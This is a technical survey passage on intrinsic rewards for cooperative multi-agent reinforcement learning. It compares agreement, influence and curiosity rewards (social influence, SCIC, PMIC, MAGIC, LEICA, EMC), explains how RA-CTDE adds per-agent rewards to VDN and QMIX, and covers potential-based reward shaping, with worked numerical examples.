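TeamReg can handle agents with different roles, because it learns a separate prediction for each teammate and does not require them to choose the same action. It also works with continuous actions. However, it needs a policy that gradients can adjust directly, so it is not easy to apply to QMIX, where an agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. TeamReg is a poor choice when the team depends on agents acting on information their teammates cannot see.

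CoachReg is more suitable when a task has a few recognisable situations that each call for a different division of labour, but every agent must be able to tell from its own view which situation the team is in. DCIR is an option when agents should sometimes behave alike and sometimes differently, although it has to learn when to do each from the team reward, which may be rare.

ELIGN is the most practical of these methods when agents must train separately, since each needs only its own observations and knowledge of how far its teammates can see. It suits tasks where predictable surroundings help the team, but it can work less well with mixed teams. Ma and colleagues found that ELIGN lost its advantage over curiosity rewards in a navigation task when they increased the team from four agents to six, half large and slow and half small and fast. They suspect the dynamics model became less accurate.

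If researchers already know a good convention, they can reward agents for following it without learning teammates' expectations. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in the card game Hanabi. One of its rewards encourages an agent to warn teammates about valuable cards that they might discard by accident. Another encourages the agent to follow a fixed rule for discarding, so that its teammates can infer more from what it does.

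## Rewarding influence or surprise instead

The models used to compute agreement rewards can also be used to compute rewards with very different effects. An agent receives an influence reward for changing what its teammates do or experience, and a surprise reward, usually called curiosity, for reaching situations where the model's prediction is wrong.

### Social influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing other agents' actions. In the version that needs no centralised training, each agent computes the reward from its own view:

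1. The agent learns to predict every other agent's next action from what it sees and from everyone's latest actions. It trains this model on the actions it has observed.
2. After acting, it predicts what a teammate will do next.
3. It swaps its own action for an alternative, keeps everything else the same, and predicts again. It repeats this for other alternatives.
4. It averages the predictions, weighting each by how likely it was to take that action. The average is the best guess about the teammate for someone who does not know what the agent did.
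5. Its reward is the divergence between the prediction for its real action and this average.

For agent $i$, the sum over the other agents is

$$r^{inf}_i = \sum_{j \ne i} D_{KL}\Bigl(p(a'_j \mid a_i, o_i)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_i} \pi_i(\tilde a_i \mid o_i)\, p(a'_j \mid \tilde a_i, o_i)\Bigr)$$

where $a'_j$ is the other agent's next action and $\tilde a_i$ runs over the actions that agent $i$ could have taken.

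Suppose the game with two enemies lasts several steps, and agent 1 currently attacks each enemy half the time. Its model predicts that agent 2 tends to follow its lead:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 attacks enemy 1 next | Agent 2 attacks enemy 2 next | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks enemy 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Attacks enemy 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

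The reward in the top row is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. The average reward, 0.21, is the mutual information between agent 1's action and agent 2's next action.

The reward would be the same if agent 2 instead tended to attack the enemy that agent 1 had left alone. The team would then split its fire, but agent 1 would have just as much influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in an uncooperative way.

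The reward also depends on how varied the agent's own actions are. If agent 1 attacks enemy 1 nine times in ten, the average prediction rises to 0.84. Attacking enemy 1 then earns only 0.015, while the rare attack on enemy 2 earns 0.72. Once agent 1 always attacks enemy 1, its reward is zero, however well the two agents cooperate. Social influence therefore encourages an agent to vary its actions enough to convey information, whereas an agreement reward can be highest when the team has settled into a routine.

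The experiments used two games in which agents collect apples. Each agent earns its own reward rather than sharing one with a team, and can gain in the short term at the group's expense. In one of the games, an agent trained for influence learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movement signalled to a neighbour that there was an apple beyond the neighbour's view. In this version of the method, the algorithm had direct access to the other agents' policies.

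Agents that used their own learned models to compute the influence reward also collected more apples as a group than agents without the reward. Agents that trained the same model but did not use it to compute a reward did better than plain agents but worse than the influence agents, so the reward helped beyond the benefit of learning to predict. The influence agents earned the reward only while the other agent was in view, because predictions about unseen agents were less reliable. Jaques and colleagues note that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

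Another experiment rewarded agents only for influence through messages. A listener trained on its own task reward can ignore a useless message, so a speaker has to send something helpful to have any influence. Agents that were influenced more often also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

### Influence on what teammates experience

An agent can affect a teammate without changing its choice of action, for example by blocking its path. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) therefore introduced two rewards, EITI and EDTI, based on what happens to other agents. EITI uses the mutual information between an agent's current state and action and another agent's next state. EDTI also takes into account how valuable the interaction is.

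Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, compared EITI and EDTI with social influence on two tasks where success is rare. In the first, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. EDTI scored 136, social influence 87 and EITI 75. In the second, the agents had to hold switches to open doors for each other. EITI succeeded 46% of the time, EDTI 34% and social influence 25%. Fayad and Ibrahim's own method, which combines a different measure of influence with a reward for novelty, beat all three on both tasks. The order on the box task is uncertain, because each method had ten runs and the results varied widely between runs.

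SCIC, a later method, starts from the observation that agents can affect each other only in some situations. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this as

$$r_i = \sum_{j \ne i} I(s'_j;\, a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $s'_j$ is teammate $j$'s next state. Suppose a teammate is about to step into an empty square that agent $i$ could also enter. If agent $i$ enters, they collide and the teammate stays where it is, and if agent $i$ goes elsewhere, the teammate moves forward. With two equally likely actions, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agents are far apart, it is zero.

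The reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so, like IAM's penalty, it can work only by drawing agents towards certain situations. But SCIC samples the alternative actions uniformly from all the actions the agent could take, not from its current policy, so an agent does not lose the reward when it settles on one action. In a chase task with five predators, results were much worse when Du and colleagues sampled these actions from the replay buffer instead.

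SCIC did well in small two-dimensional tasks, including one where agents had to spread out to separate landmarks. The best intrinsic reward weight on the chase task was 0.01, out of five values tested between 0 and 0.5.

### Good and bad cooperation

Agents' actions can depend strongly on each other and still be poor choices. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which two agents rescue animals. The team earns 11 if both rescue animal A, 7 if both rescue B and 5 if both rescue C, but it loses 30 if one goes for A while the other goes for B. A pair that always rescues C together is perfectly coordinated but earns less than half of what it could, and any attempt to switch to A risks a large loss. Methods that simply maximised mutual information were more likely than PMIC to settle on B or C.

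PMIC measures coordination by the mutual information between the full state $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$:

$$I(s; \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{H}(\mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{H}(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$$

This is high when the team behaves differently in different states but consistently within each one. PMIC then treats successful and unsuccessful episodes differently. It stores an episode in a "good" buffer if its return beats both the recent average and the worst episode already there. All other episodes go into a "bad" buffer, which discards the oldest first. One neural network learns to estimate mutual information from the good buffer and another from the bad one. The reward is

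$$r^{PMIC} = \alpha\, \hat I_{good}(s, \mathbf{a}) - \beta\, \hat I_{bad}(s, \mathbf{a})$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Each network gives high scores to combinations of state and joint action that resemble those in its own buffer, so the reward encourages the team to repeat what it did in its best episodes and avoid what it did in the others.

Li and colleagues tested this by controlling which episodes went into the good buffer. When both agents rescued A in those episodes, a new team quickly learned to rescue A, and when both rescued C, it learned to rescue C. Adding the negative term to a team that had already settled on a poor choice gradually raised the team's rewards.

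The method depends heavily on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Sorting by return can also rank lucky episodes above well-played ones. In SMACv2, the good buffer may fill up with battles that had easy random starts. The reward would then favour actions that suit those starts, even if the team played better from hard ones.

### How MAGIC measures delayed influence

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of SCIC, which measures effects only one step ahead and rewards harmful effects as much as helpful ones. MAGIC runs only during training and needs the full state.

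For each recorded step and each agent $i$, the algorithm compares what happened with what might have happened:

1. It keeps the state and the teammates' actions fixed and replaces agent $i$'s action with a randomly chosen valid alternative. It does this $K = 64$ times.
2. A learned forward model, which predicts the next full state from the current state and joint action, simulates the real action and each alternative for $H$ steps.
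3. After the first simulated step, every agent follows its current policy. A change in agent $i$'s action can therefore alter how its teammates respond later.
4. The algorithm extracts each teammate's features $z_j$, such as its position and health, and measures how far they differ between the real action and the alternatives.

With equal weight on each step, the effect score for a team of $N$ agents is

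$$\tilde c_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl\| z_j(\hat s_{t+h}) - z_j(\hat s^{(k)}_{t+h}) \bigr\|_2$$

where $\hat s_{t+h}$ is the predicted state after the real action and $\hat s^{(k)}_{t+h}$ the one after alternative $k$.

Suppose agent 1 stands in a doorway and a teammate behind it can enter only once the doorway is empty. Agent 1 moves on, and the teammate's positions over the next three steps are 0, 1 and 2. If agent 1 had waited one step before moving on, the teammate's positions would have been 0, 0 and 1. The differences are 0, 1 and 1, so the score is about 0.67. A method that looked only one step ahead would find no influence.

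The algorithm scales and clips this score to get $c_i$, then multiplies it by a gate that depends on whether the step was good for the team:

$$A = r^{ext} + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad r_i^{int} = \lambda\, \sigma(\bar A)\, c_i$$

$V(s)$ estimates the future team reward from state $s$, so $A$ is positive when the step turned out better than expected. $\bar A$ is $A$ minus its recent average, divided by its recent spread. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts $\bar A$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the intrinsic weight. $V$ is trained only on the team reward, so a high intrinsic reward cannot by itself raise $\sigma(\bar A)$.

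The gate reduces the reward for harmful influence but does not remove it. It lets through half of the score for a step of average quality, 73% for a step one standard deviation better, and 27% for a step one standard deviation worse. The gate also depends on the quality of the whole team's step, not on agent $i$'s part in it. If one agent blocks a teammate just as another kills an enemy, the gate may open and reward the agent that got in the way.

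Yu and colleagues prove that the intrinsic reward cannot change which policy is best if it is small enough relative to the gap in return between the best policy and every other. This condition is strict. With five agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and an intrinsic reward of up to 0.1 per step, the gap would have to be more than 50.

### MAGIC's results

Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC on five SMAC maps and one SMACv2 map, Protoss5v5, with five seeds per method. They added MAGIC, SCIC and PMIC to the same MAPPO learner. The table shows final win rates on three of the maps and the average over all six.

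| Method | 3s5z | corridor | Protoss5v5 | Average of six maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.4% | 48.2% | 36.8% | 64.8% |
| PMIC | 89.3% | 61.2% | 44.3% | 69.4% |
| MAPPO | 94.1% | 54.8% | 47.5% | 73.3% |
| SCIC | 95.2% | 72.6% | 52.4% | 78.1% |
| MAGIC | 97.8% | 83.4% | 66.5% | 86.0% |

MAGIC had the highest win rate on every map. Its lead over plain MAPPO was less than 4 points on 3s5z, where agents can do well without looking at the enemy, and almost 29 points on corridor, where open-loop teams failed. PMIC did worse than plain MAPPO on every map except corridor. Li and colleagues had found that PMIC improved on a different learner, RODE, across six SMAC maps, so the benefit may depend on the learner or on how well the researchers tuned PMIC's two weights.

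Both the longer horizon and the gate contribute to MAGIC's performance. On corridor, 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, the full method with three simulated steps averaged 88.8%, compared with 75.6% for MAPPO. Removing the gate lowered the average to 84.4%, and keeping the gate but simulating only one step lowered it to 82.5%. About half of the gain over MAPPO therefore remained without any delayed influence. Shortening the horizon did more harm on average, but removing the gate did slightly more on 5m_vs_6m.

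Simulating further ahead helps only while the forward model can still tell which actions make a difference. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separation score, where 1 means that the predicted effects perfectly distinguish actions with large real effects from those with small ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the same three maps, the results were:

| Simulated steps | Separation score | Win rate |
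|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2% |

At ten steps, the predicted effects were essentially random, and the team did 7 points worse than with no intrinsic reward. Adding noise to the forward model at three steps had the same result on 5m_vs_6m. With the most noise, the win rate fell from 95.6% to 82.4%, below MAPPO's 90.5%. Anyone using MAGIC should therefore check the separation score before trusting the reward, because a model with a small prediction error on ordinary play may still rank alternative actions incorrectly.

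The method also takes work to set up because, in StarCraft, the algorithm has to convert each predicted state back into each agent's observation and available actions. With five agents, 64 alternatives and three steps, each recorded step requires 960 model predictions, although Yu and colleagues report that training took only about 10% longer than with SCIC.

### Influence when the opponents change

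SMAC always uses the same scripted enemy, so a team can learn habits that work only against that enemy. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) train teams against varied opponents with LEICA, a method that rewards influence on the opponents instead of on teammates.

LEICA divides the state into features that the team's actions change directly, such as the team's positions, and features that depend mainly on the enemy or the environment. It then learns how the second group responds to the first. LEICA gives each directly controlled feature a weight, which is higher if a small change in that feature would strongly affect the enemy's predicted response or the team's estimated future reward. The weights depend more on the enemy's response early in training and more on future reward later.

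LEICA rewards an agent for changing the heavily weighted features more than it usually would. For example, if a move shifts the agent's position by 1, the average shift under its policy is 0.4, and the weight on position is 0.5, the reward is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.3$. Standing still would give −0.2. The reward averages zero over the agent's policy, so it favours particular actions, whereas SCIC's reward favours particular situations. Without the comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, LEICA did worse than plain MAPPO.

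Kim and colleagues tested LEICA on five SMAX battles with varied enemy strategies and starting distances. Against opponents from training, its average win rate was 78.2%, compared with 61.0% for MAPPO. Against new opponents, LEICA averaged 59.5% and MAPPO 34.5%. A version of MAPPO that learned to recognise the type of opponent reached only 40.1% against new ones, so recognising the opponent was not enough to match LEICA.

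Both parts of the weighting helped. In the tests with ten training configurations, a version of LEICA with the state divided by hand won 56.5% of battles against new opponents. It won 40.2% when the weights depended only on the enemy's response and 37.1% when they depended only on future reward. However, the reward measures only the size of a change, so the agents still need the team reward to learn which changes help. The enemies in these battles react to the team but do not learn.

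*Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards influence unequally, encouraging agents to concentrate it on the same key parts of the state.

### Curiosity about Q-values

Curiosity methods reward prediction errors because they tend to be large in unfamiliar situations. In a team, predicting the full state can lead agents to spend a long time on combinations that do not matter, because there are so many possible ones. Predicting one agent's observations avoids much of this, but those observations may reveal little about its teammates.

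Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*, proposed predicting each agent's Q-values instead. Their method, EMC, trains a separate VDN team on the team reward alone. A predictor network $\tilde Q_i$ then learns to reproduce each agent's Q-values from its history, and the average error becomes a reward for the whole team:

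$$r^{int} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl\| \tilde Q_i(\tau_i, \cdot) - Q_i(\tau_i, \cdot) \bigr\|_2$$

This is almost IAM's formula with the opposite sign, so EMC rewards a large distance and IAM penalizes it. But EMC's distance measures how unfamiliar an agent's own history is to the predictor, while IAM's measures how much the agent's preferences change when it takes a teammate's place.

Zheng and colleagues justify their choice with the same analysis of VDN that Zhang and colleagues later used for IAM. An agent's Q-values partly reflect its teammates' behaviour, so they keep changing in situations where the agents affect each other's rewards, and the predictor keeps making errors there. The reward fades in familiar situations where the Q-values have settled.

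One test placed two agents on opposite sides of a wall. They earned 10 points if they reached their goals at the same time, but lost points if only one arrived. With a penalty of 2, only teams trained with EMC's reward learned to win. Teams rewarded for curiosity about the full state explored without preference, and those rewarded for curiosity about their own observations gathered near the goals but did not learn to arrive together.

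Curiosity can also attract agents to randomness, which they can never learn to predict. Zheng and colleagues added an area with random rewards to the same game. Agents whose curiosity was based on the temporal-difference error, which includes the latest reward, tended to get stuck there. EMC's agents left and found the goals, because its predictor learns to match a slowly changing copy of the Q-values and its errors shrink with repeated visits. EMC still had trouble when at least 30% of the agents' moves were random.

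EMC did best on six of 17 StarCraft maps, tied for best on eight and fell behind on three. Its performance is not all due to curiosity, since EMC also stores the best return it has achieved from each state and trains towards it. Without curiosity, it failed on a map that was hard to explore but did just as well on two easier ones. Zheng and colleagues set the initial intrinsic weight to 0.05 on the three hardest maps and 0.0001 on the others, and reduced it by 10% every 200,000 steps.

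### Choosing between agreement, influence and surprise

| | Agreement | Influence | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns more reward | Behaviour or preferences close to a model's expectation | Actions or situations that change what others do or experience | Situations where a model predicts badly |
| Data needed in training | The agent's own observations for IAM and ELIGN, teammates' policies for TeamReg | Others' visible actions for social influence, the full state for MAGIC | All agents' histories and Q-values for EMC |
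| Effect of a settled routine | The reward can stay at its highest | Social influence falls to zero, but MAGIC's reward can continue | The reward fades |
| When it misleads | Teammates need to do different things, or share a bad habit | Influence is harmful, or the model misjudges alternatives | Events are random or irrelevant to the task |

The published experiments do not show which of the three works best. Yu and colleagues did not compare MAGIC with an agreement reward or with EMC, and social influence was designed for agents with separate rewards. The choice therefore has to depend on why the team fails.

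If the agents almost never succeed, curiosity is the most suitable reward, because it can lead them to joint behaviour they have not yet tried. An agreement reward might make them settle on a behaviour too early, and MAGIC's gate has little information to use until the value function has learned from some successes. The weight on the intrinsic reward should fall over time, as in EMC, so that exploration does not compete with the task once the team has found a good plan.

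A delayed influence reward fits better than IAM when one agent has to prepare the way for another, by clearing a path or drawing enemies away. IAM could penalise this behaviour because the two agents need different preferences. MAGIC is the stronger choice when the simulator provides the full state and the forward model passes the separation test. Agents that must train separately can use social influence, but only if they can see how their teammates react.

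Agreement is most useful when the agents already know several good options but often choose different ones, as in the game with two enemies. Influence could help there too if one agent acts first and the other follows. When both must choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other's choice, so they need to share a preference beforehand.

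## Adding a separate reward for each agent to a team-trained learner

VDN and QMIX learn from one number per step, the team's temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r^{ext} + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^-_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{a}') - Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a})$$

The superscript minus marks the older copy of the networks that computes the target. This formula takes only one reward, but an agreement reward differs from agent to agent, so the algorithm has to either combine the separate rewards into one or compute a separate error for each agent.

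### Ways to add the rewards

Independent Q-learning avoids the problem because each agent has its own error, $r^{ext} + \beta r^{int}_i + \gamma \max Q^-_i - Q_i$, which can include its intrinsic reward directly. But this gives up value factorisation, and each agent again treats its teammates as part of the environment.

Zheng and colleagues add the average of the agents' intrinsic rewards to the team error. This suits EMC's curiosity reward, which is meant for the whole team, but works less well for an agreement reward, because an agent that disagrees with everyone receives the same penalty as its teammates.

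Another option is to learn the individual rewards, as Du, Han and colleagues (2019) do in *LIIR*. Each agent has a "proxy" value function that includes its own intrinsic reward and guides its policy. The algorithm adjusts these intrinsic rewards to increase the expected team reward. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to reward, but the method has little to learn from when team rewards are rare. Among related methods, *AIIR-MIX* (2023) uses a network to combine the intrinsic and team rewards, and *LIGS* (2021) learns in which states to add a reward. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with value factorisation and leaves the researcher to set the weight between the two kinds of reward.

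IAM uses a scheme that Zhang and colleagues call reward-additive CTDE, or RA-CTDE. RA-CTDE keeps the team's Q-value but gives each agent its own copy of the error, and the algorithm can add that agent's reward to its copy.

### The RA-CTDE theorem

The team's loss is the squared error, $L = \delta^2$. Agent $i$'s network has parameters $\theta_i$, which affect this loss only by changing $Q_i$, which in turn changes $Q_{tot}$. If the algorithm holds the target fixed, as usual, the chain rule gives

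$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\delta \cdot \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \cdot \frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The first factor is the same for every agent. The second is the weight that the mixing network currently gives to agent $i$, which is always 1 in VDN. The third depends only on the agent's own network.

RA-CTDE replaces the team loss with one loss per agent:

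$$L_i = -2\bar\delta \cdot Q_{tot}$$

The bar means the algorithm treats the error as a constant when it computes gradients. Differentiating $L_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ gives the expression above, so each agent's network gets the same update as under the team loss. The mixing network's parameters $\phi$ appear in every $L_i$ and get the same gradient from each, so the average of these gradients equals the gradient under the team loss. These two results make up the theorem, so without intrinsic rewards, RA-CTDE is VDN or QMIX written differently.

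The benefit is that each agent now has a copy of the error that the algorithm can change separately:

$$\delta_i = \delta + \beta\, r^{int}_i$$

Researchers should track progress with the squared error rather than the value of $L_i$. With an error of 1 and a team value of 5, $L_i$ equals −10, and it can rise or fall while learning goes well.

The published pseudocode swaps the symbols for the parameters of the action model and the mixing network, and it updates the agents one after another inside a loop. If the program recalculates the error after each update, later agents learn from a different error than earlier ones, and the mixing network takes $n$ steps instead of one. To match the theorem, the program should compute all the gradients before applying them together.

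### VDN as independent learning with an extra term

In VDN, the team's values are sums, so the error can be rearranged as

$$\delta = r^{ext} + R_i + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q^-_i(\tau'_i, a'_i) - Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \Bigl(\gamma \max_{a'_j} Q^-_j(\tau'_j, a'_j) - Q_j(\tau_j, a_j)\Bigr)$$

Without $R_i$, this is agent $i$'s error under independent Q-learning. VDN therefore amounts to independent learning plus a term computed from teammates' values. Zhang and colleagues interpret this term as an intrinsic reward.

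The extra term stops the agents from each counting the whole team reward in their own values. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1, agent 1's value is 0 and agent 2's is already 1. If agent 1 learned independently, its error would be 1 and its value would rise to 1 as well. In VDN, the extra term $R_1$ is −1, so agent 1's error is 0 and its value does not change.

Suppose instead that two agents have values of 2 and 3, the team reward is 1 and the discounted value of the next step is 5. The team error is $1 + 5 - (2 + 3) = 1$. Let agent 1 account for 1.9 of that next value and agent 2 for 3.1, and let their intrinsic rewards be −0.5 and −0.1 with a weight of 1. The errors under each scheme are:

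| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning, team reward only | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| VDN, team reward only | 1 | 1 |
| Independent learning with intrinsic rewards | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| VDN with the average intrinsic reward | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| VDN with RA-CTDE | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues use the rearranged formula to justify adding IAM's reward to the error, on the grounds that VDN already has an individual term there. But VDN's term makes all the agents' errors equal, and adding separate intrinsic rewards makes them unequal. The formula shows where such a reward can be added, but does not prove that adding it preserves any of VDN's properties.

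### What happens when the rewards differ

In the example, agent 1 now learns as though the team's value should be 5.5, and agent 2 learns as though it should be 5.9. These values cannot both be right, because there is only one team value. In QMIX, the mixing network receives the average gradient, so it learns from the average intrinsic reward, as it would under EMC's scheme.

Suppose both agents keep a simple table of values, the rewards and next value stay the same, and each update adds a tenth of the error. The team's value will rise from 5 and stop at 5.7, where agent 1's error of −0.2 cancels agent 2's error of 0.2. But the individual values never settle, because each further update lowers agent 1's by 0.02 and raises agent 2's by 0.02. Both errors depend on the sum of the values, so the updates don't correct the gap between them.

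If an agent's Q-values drift by the same amount for every action, its choices do not change. With a neural network, the drift may differ between actions, so researchers should record each agent's average Q-value during training and check whether the averages keep moving apart.

The team value in the target creates another limitation because, in VDN, it is trained to predict the team reward plus the average intrinsic reward. Every agent's error uses this value to evaluate the next step, so an agent's own intrinsic reward counts in full at the current step, but its future intrinsic rewards count only as part of the average.

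This matters for IAM, whose reward can guide behaviour only through future situations. The earlier advantage of about 0.17 for moving left applies to an independent learner. In a VDN team of five using RA-CTDE, it shrinks to about 0.035 if the teammates' rewards do not change.

Zhang and colleagues argue that separate rewards can "reward good and bad actions differently". LEICA's reward can do this because it depends on the agent's current action, but IAM's reward does not depend on that action. Separate rewards still did better than averaged ones in their StarCraft experiments. One possible reason is that each update changes only the value of the action taken. If an agent agrees less than its teammates do, the action it takes most often loses value faster than its rarely used ones, which may encourage it to try something else.

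### Shared networks and mixing weights

The theorem assumes that the agents have separate networks, but many QMIX implementations share one network among all agents. Every loss $L_i$ then trains the shared network through all the agents' Q-values. In the example, the two losses push the network in the same direction with strengths of 0.5 and 0.9. Their sum, 1.4, is twice the averaged error of 0.7, so the separate rewards have the same effect as EMC's average with an unintended increase in step size.

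To keep the rewards separate, the program has to block gradients through teammates' Q-values in each loss, so that $L_i$ trains the shared network only through $Q_i$. When there are no intrinsic rewards, the gradients of these losses still add up to the original gradient.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFER*, derived a similar split for shared networks. They give each agent an ordinary single-agent loss and solve for the individual reward that leaves the total gradient unchanged:

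$$r_i = \delta\, \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} - \gamma Q^-_i + Q_i$$

In VDN, this is the team reward plus the same teammates' term $R_i$. *Heuristics-Assisted Experience Replay Strategy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to methods with a central value function. It aims to identify which experiences to replay most often, rather than to add intrinsic rewards. For example, in a StarCraft team with one healer and nine fighters, the healer's experience is unusual, and the algorithm may learn more from replaying it.

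DIFFER's formula also suggests adding an intrinsic reward in QMIX to each agent's individual reward, where the mixing weight would not scale it. RA-CTDE multiplies both the team error and the intrinsic reward by the agent's mixing weight, so an agent with a mixing weight near zero learns almost nothing from either. With a team error of 1, an intrinsic reward of −0.5 and a mixing weight of 0.2, the agent's learning signal under RA-CTDE is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.1$. Adding the intrinsic reward to DIFFER's individual reward would instead give $0.2 \times 1 - 0.5 = -0.3$, which would change the Q-value in the opposite direction.

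### How an added reward changes the best policy

None of these schemes guarantees that the team will still learn to do its original task. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) demonstrates the danger with a small two-agent game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents earn 10 if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones.

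One version included a bonus of 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for reaching the state where the agents have failed to match. Failing to match then became the best outcome, and the agents learned to do it.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The researcher assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

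An agent that moves to a state with higher potential gains a bonus, but pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agents cannot change where they start, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

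In one version of the game, Devlin and Kudenko gave the starting state a potential of 5, the risky route 10 and successful matching 15. The discount factor was 1. The total rewards were:

| Outcome | Task reward | With the fixed bonuses | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky route, same action | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Risky route, different actions | −10 | 30 | −15 |
| Safe route | 9 | 9 | 4 |

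Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this method for a single agent in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced several well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that were not potential-based. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any such bonus can make a worse policy look best in some task.

With several agents, the guarantee concerns Nash equilibria, which are joint policies where no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, even if only some agents receive it. But a task can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents find. Over 100 runs, agents without shaping learned the best joint policy 72% of the time. The potentials above raised this to 100%. Potentials that favoured a mismatch lowered it to 0%, although those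 agents settled on the safe route rather than the mismatch.

This suits the purpose of an agreement reward. In the game with two enemies, attacking either one together is an equilibrium, so the agents only need help choosing the same enemy. Ideally, the extra reward would influence that choice without making any worse policy look better.

### IAM's reward is not potential-based

IAM penalises disagreement at every step and never offsets the penalty later. The total penalty therefore depends on how the agents behave and how long the episode lasts. Since the added reward is never positive, agents can also reduce the total penalty by ending the episode early.

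Suppose a football drill gives a reward of 1 for a goal and ends if the attackers lose the ball. Let the average disagreement be 1 per step, with an intrinsic weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99. Losing the ball after 10 steps gives a total discounted penalty of about 0.10. Continuing to step 50 raises the penalty to about 0.40, and a goal at that point has a discounted value of about 0.61. Continuing the attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of scoring is above about 49%, whereas any chance would be enough under the team reward alone.

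The simplest correction is to use agreement as the potential. If $\Phi_i$ is IAM's reward for the current observation, agent $i$ receives

$$F_i = \gamma\, \Phi_i(o'_i) - \Phi_i(o_i)$$

This rewards an agent for moving towards agreement instead of penalising it for every step of disagreement. Moving from a situation with a reward of −2.47 to one with −0.71 earns about 1.77, and moving back loses about 1.74. The average of the agents' shaping rewards is also potential-based, so the guarantee also applies to a team reward built as in EMC. The published proofs don't cover RA-CTDE's separate errors, because its agents share one team value instead of each learning its own.

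The potential has to satisfy three conditions:

- It must use the same discount factor as the learner.
- It must be zero after the last step. Otherwise agents can gain by ending the episode in a state with high potential.
- The number that the algorithm adds when an agent reaches a state must equal the number it subtracts when the agent leaves. IAM's networks keep changing, so the program should calculate all the potentials for a replayed episode with the same version of the networks.

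The original proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the method to changing potentials. In their 2011 paper, they argued that the same reasoning holds for potentials based on observations, which IAM would need. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later used potential-based rewards in CTDE with neural networks, though its potentials come from a researcher's knowledge of the task.

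### Paying the reward back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, propose another correction, called PBIM. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards $F_0, F_1, \dots$ as usual until the last step of an episode with $N$ steps. The algorithm then replaces the last reward with

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

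which makes the discounted total exactly zero. For example, if the first two rewards in a three-step episode are −2 and −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the last reward is $2/0.81 + 1/0.9 \approx 3.58$. Discounting it by two steps gives 2.9, which cancels the earlier $-2 - 0.9$.

PBIM works for any intrinsic reward that does not depend on the agent's later actions. IAM's reward meets this condition because it uses only the current observation and the current networks.

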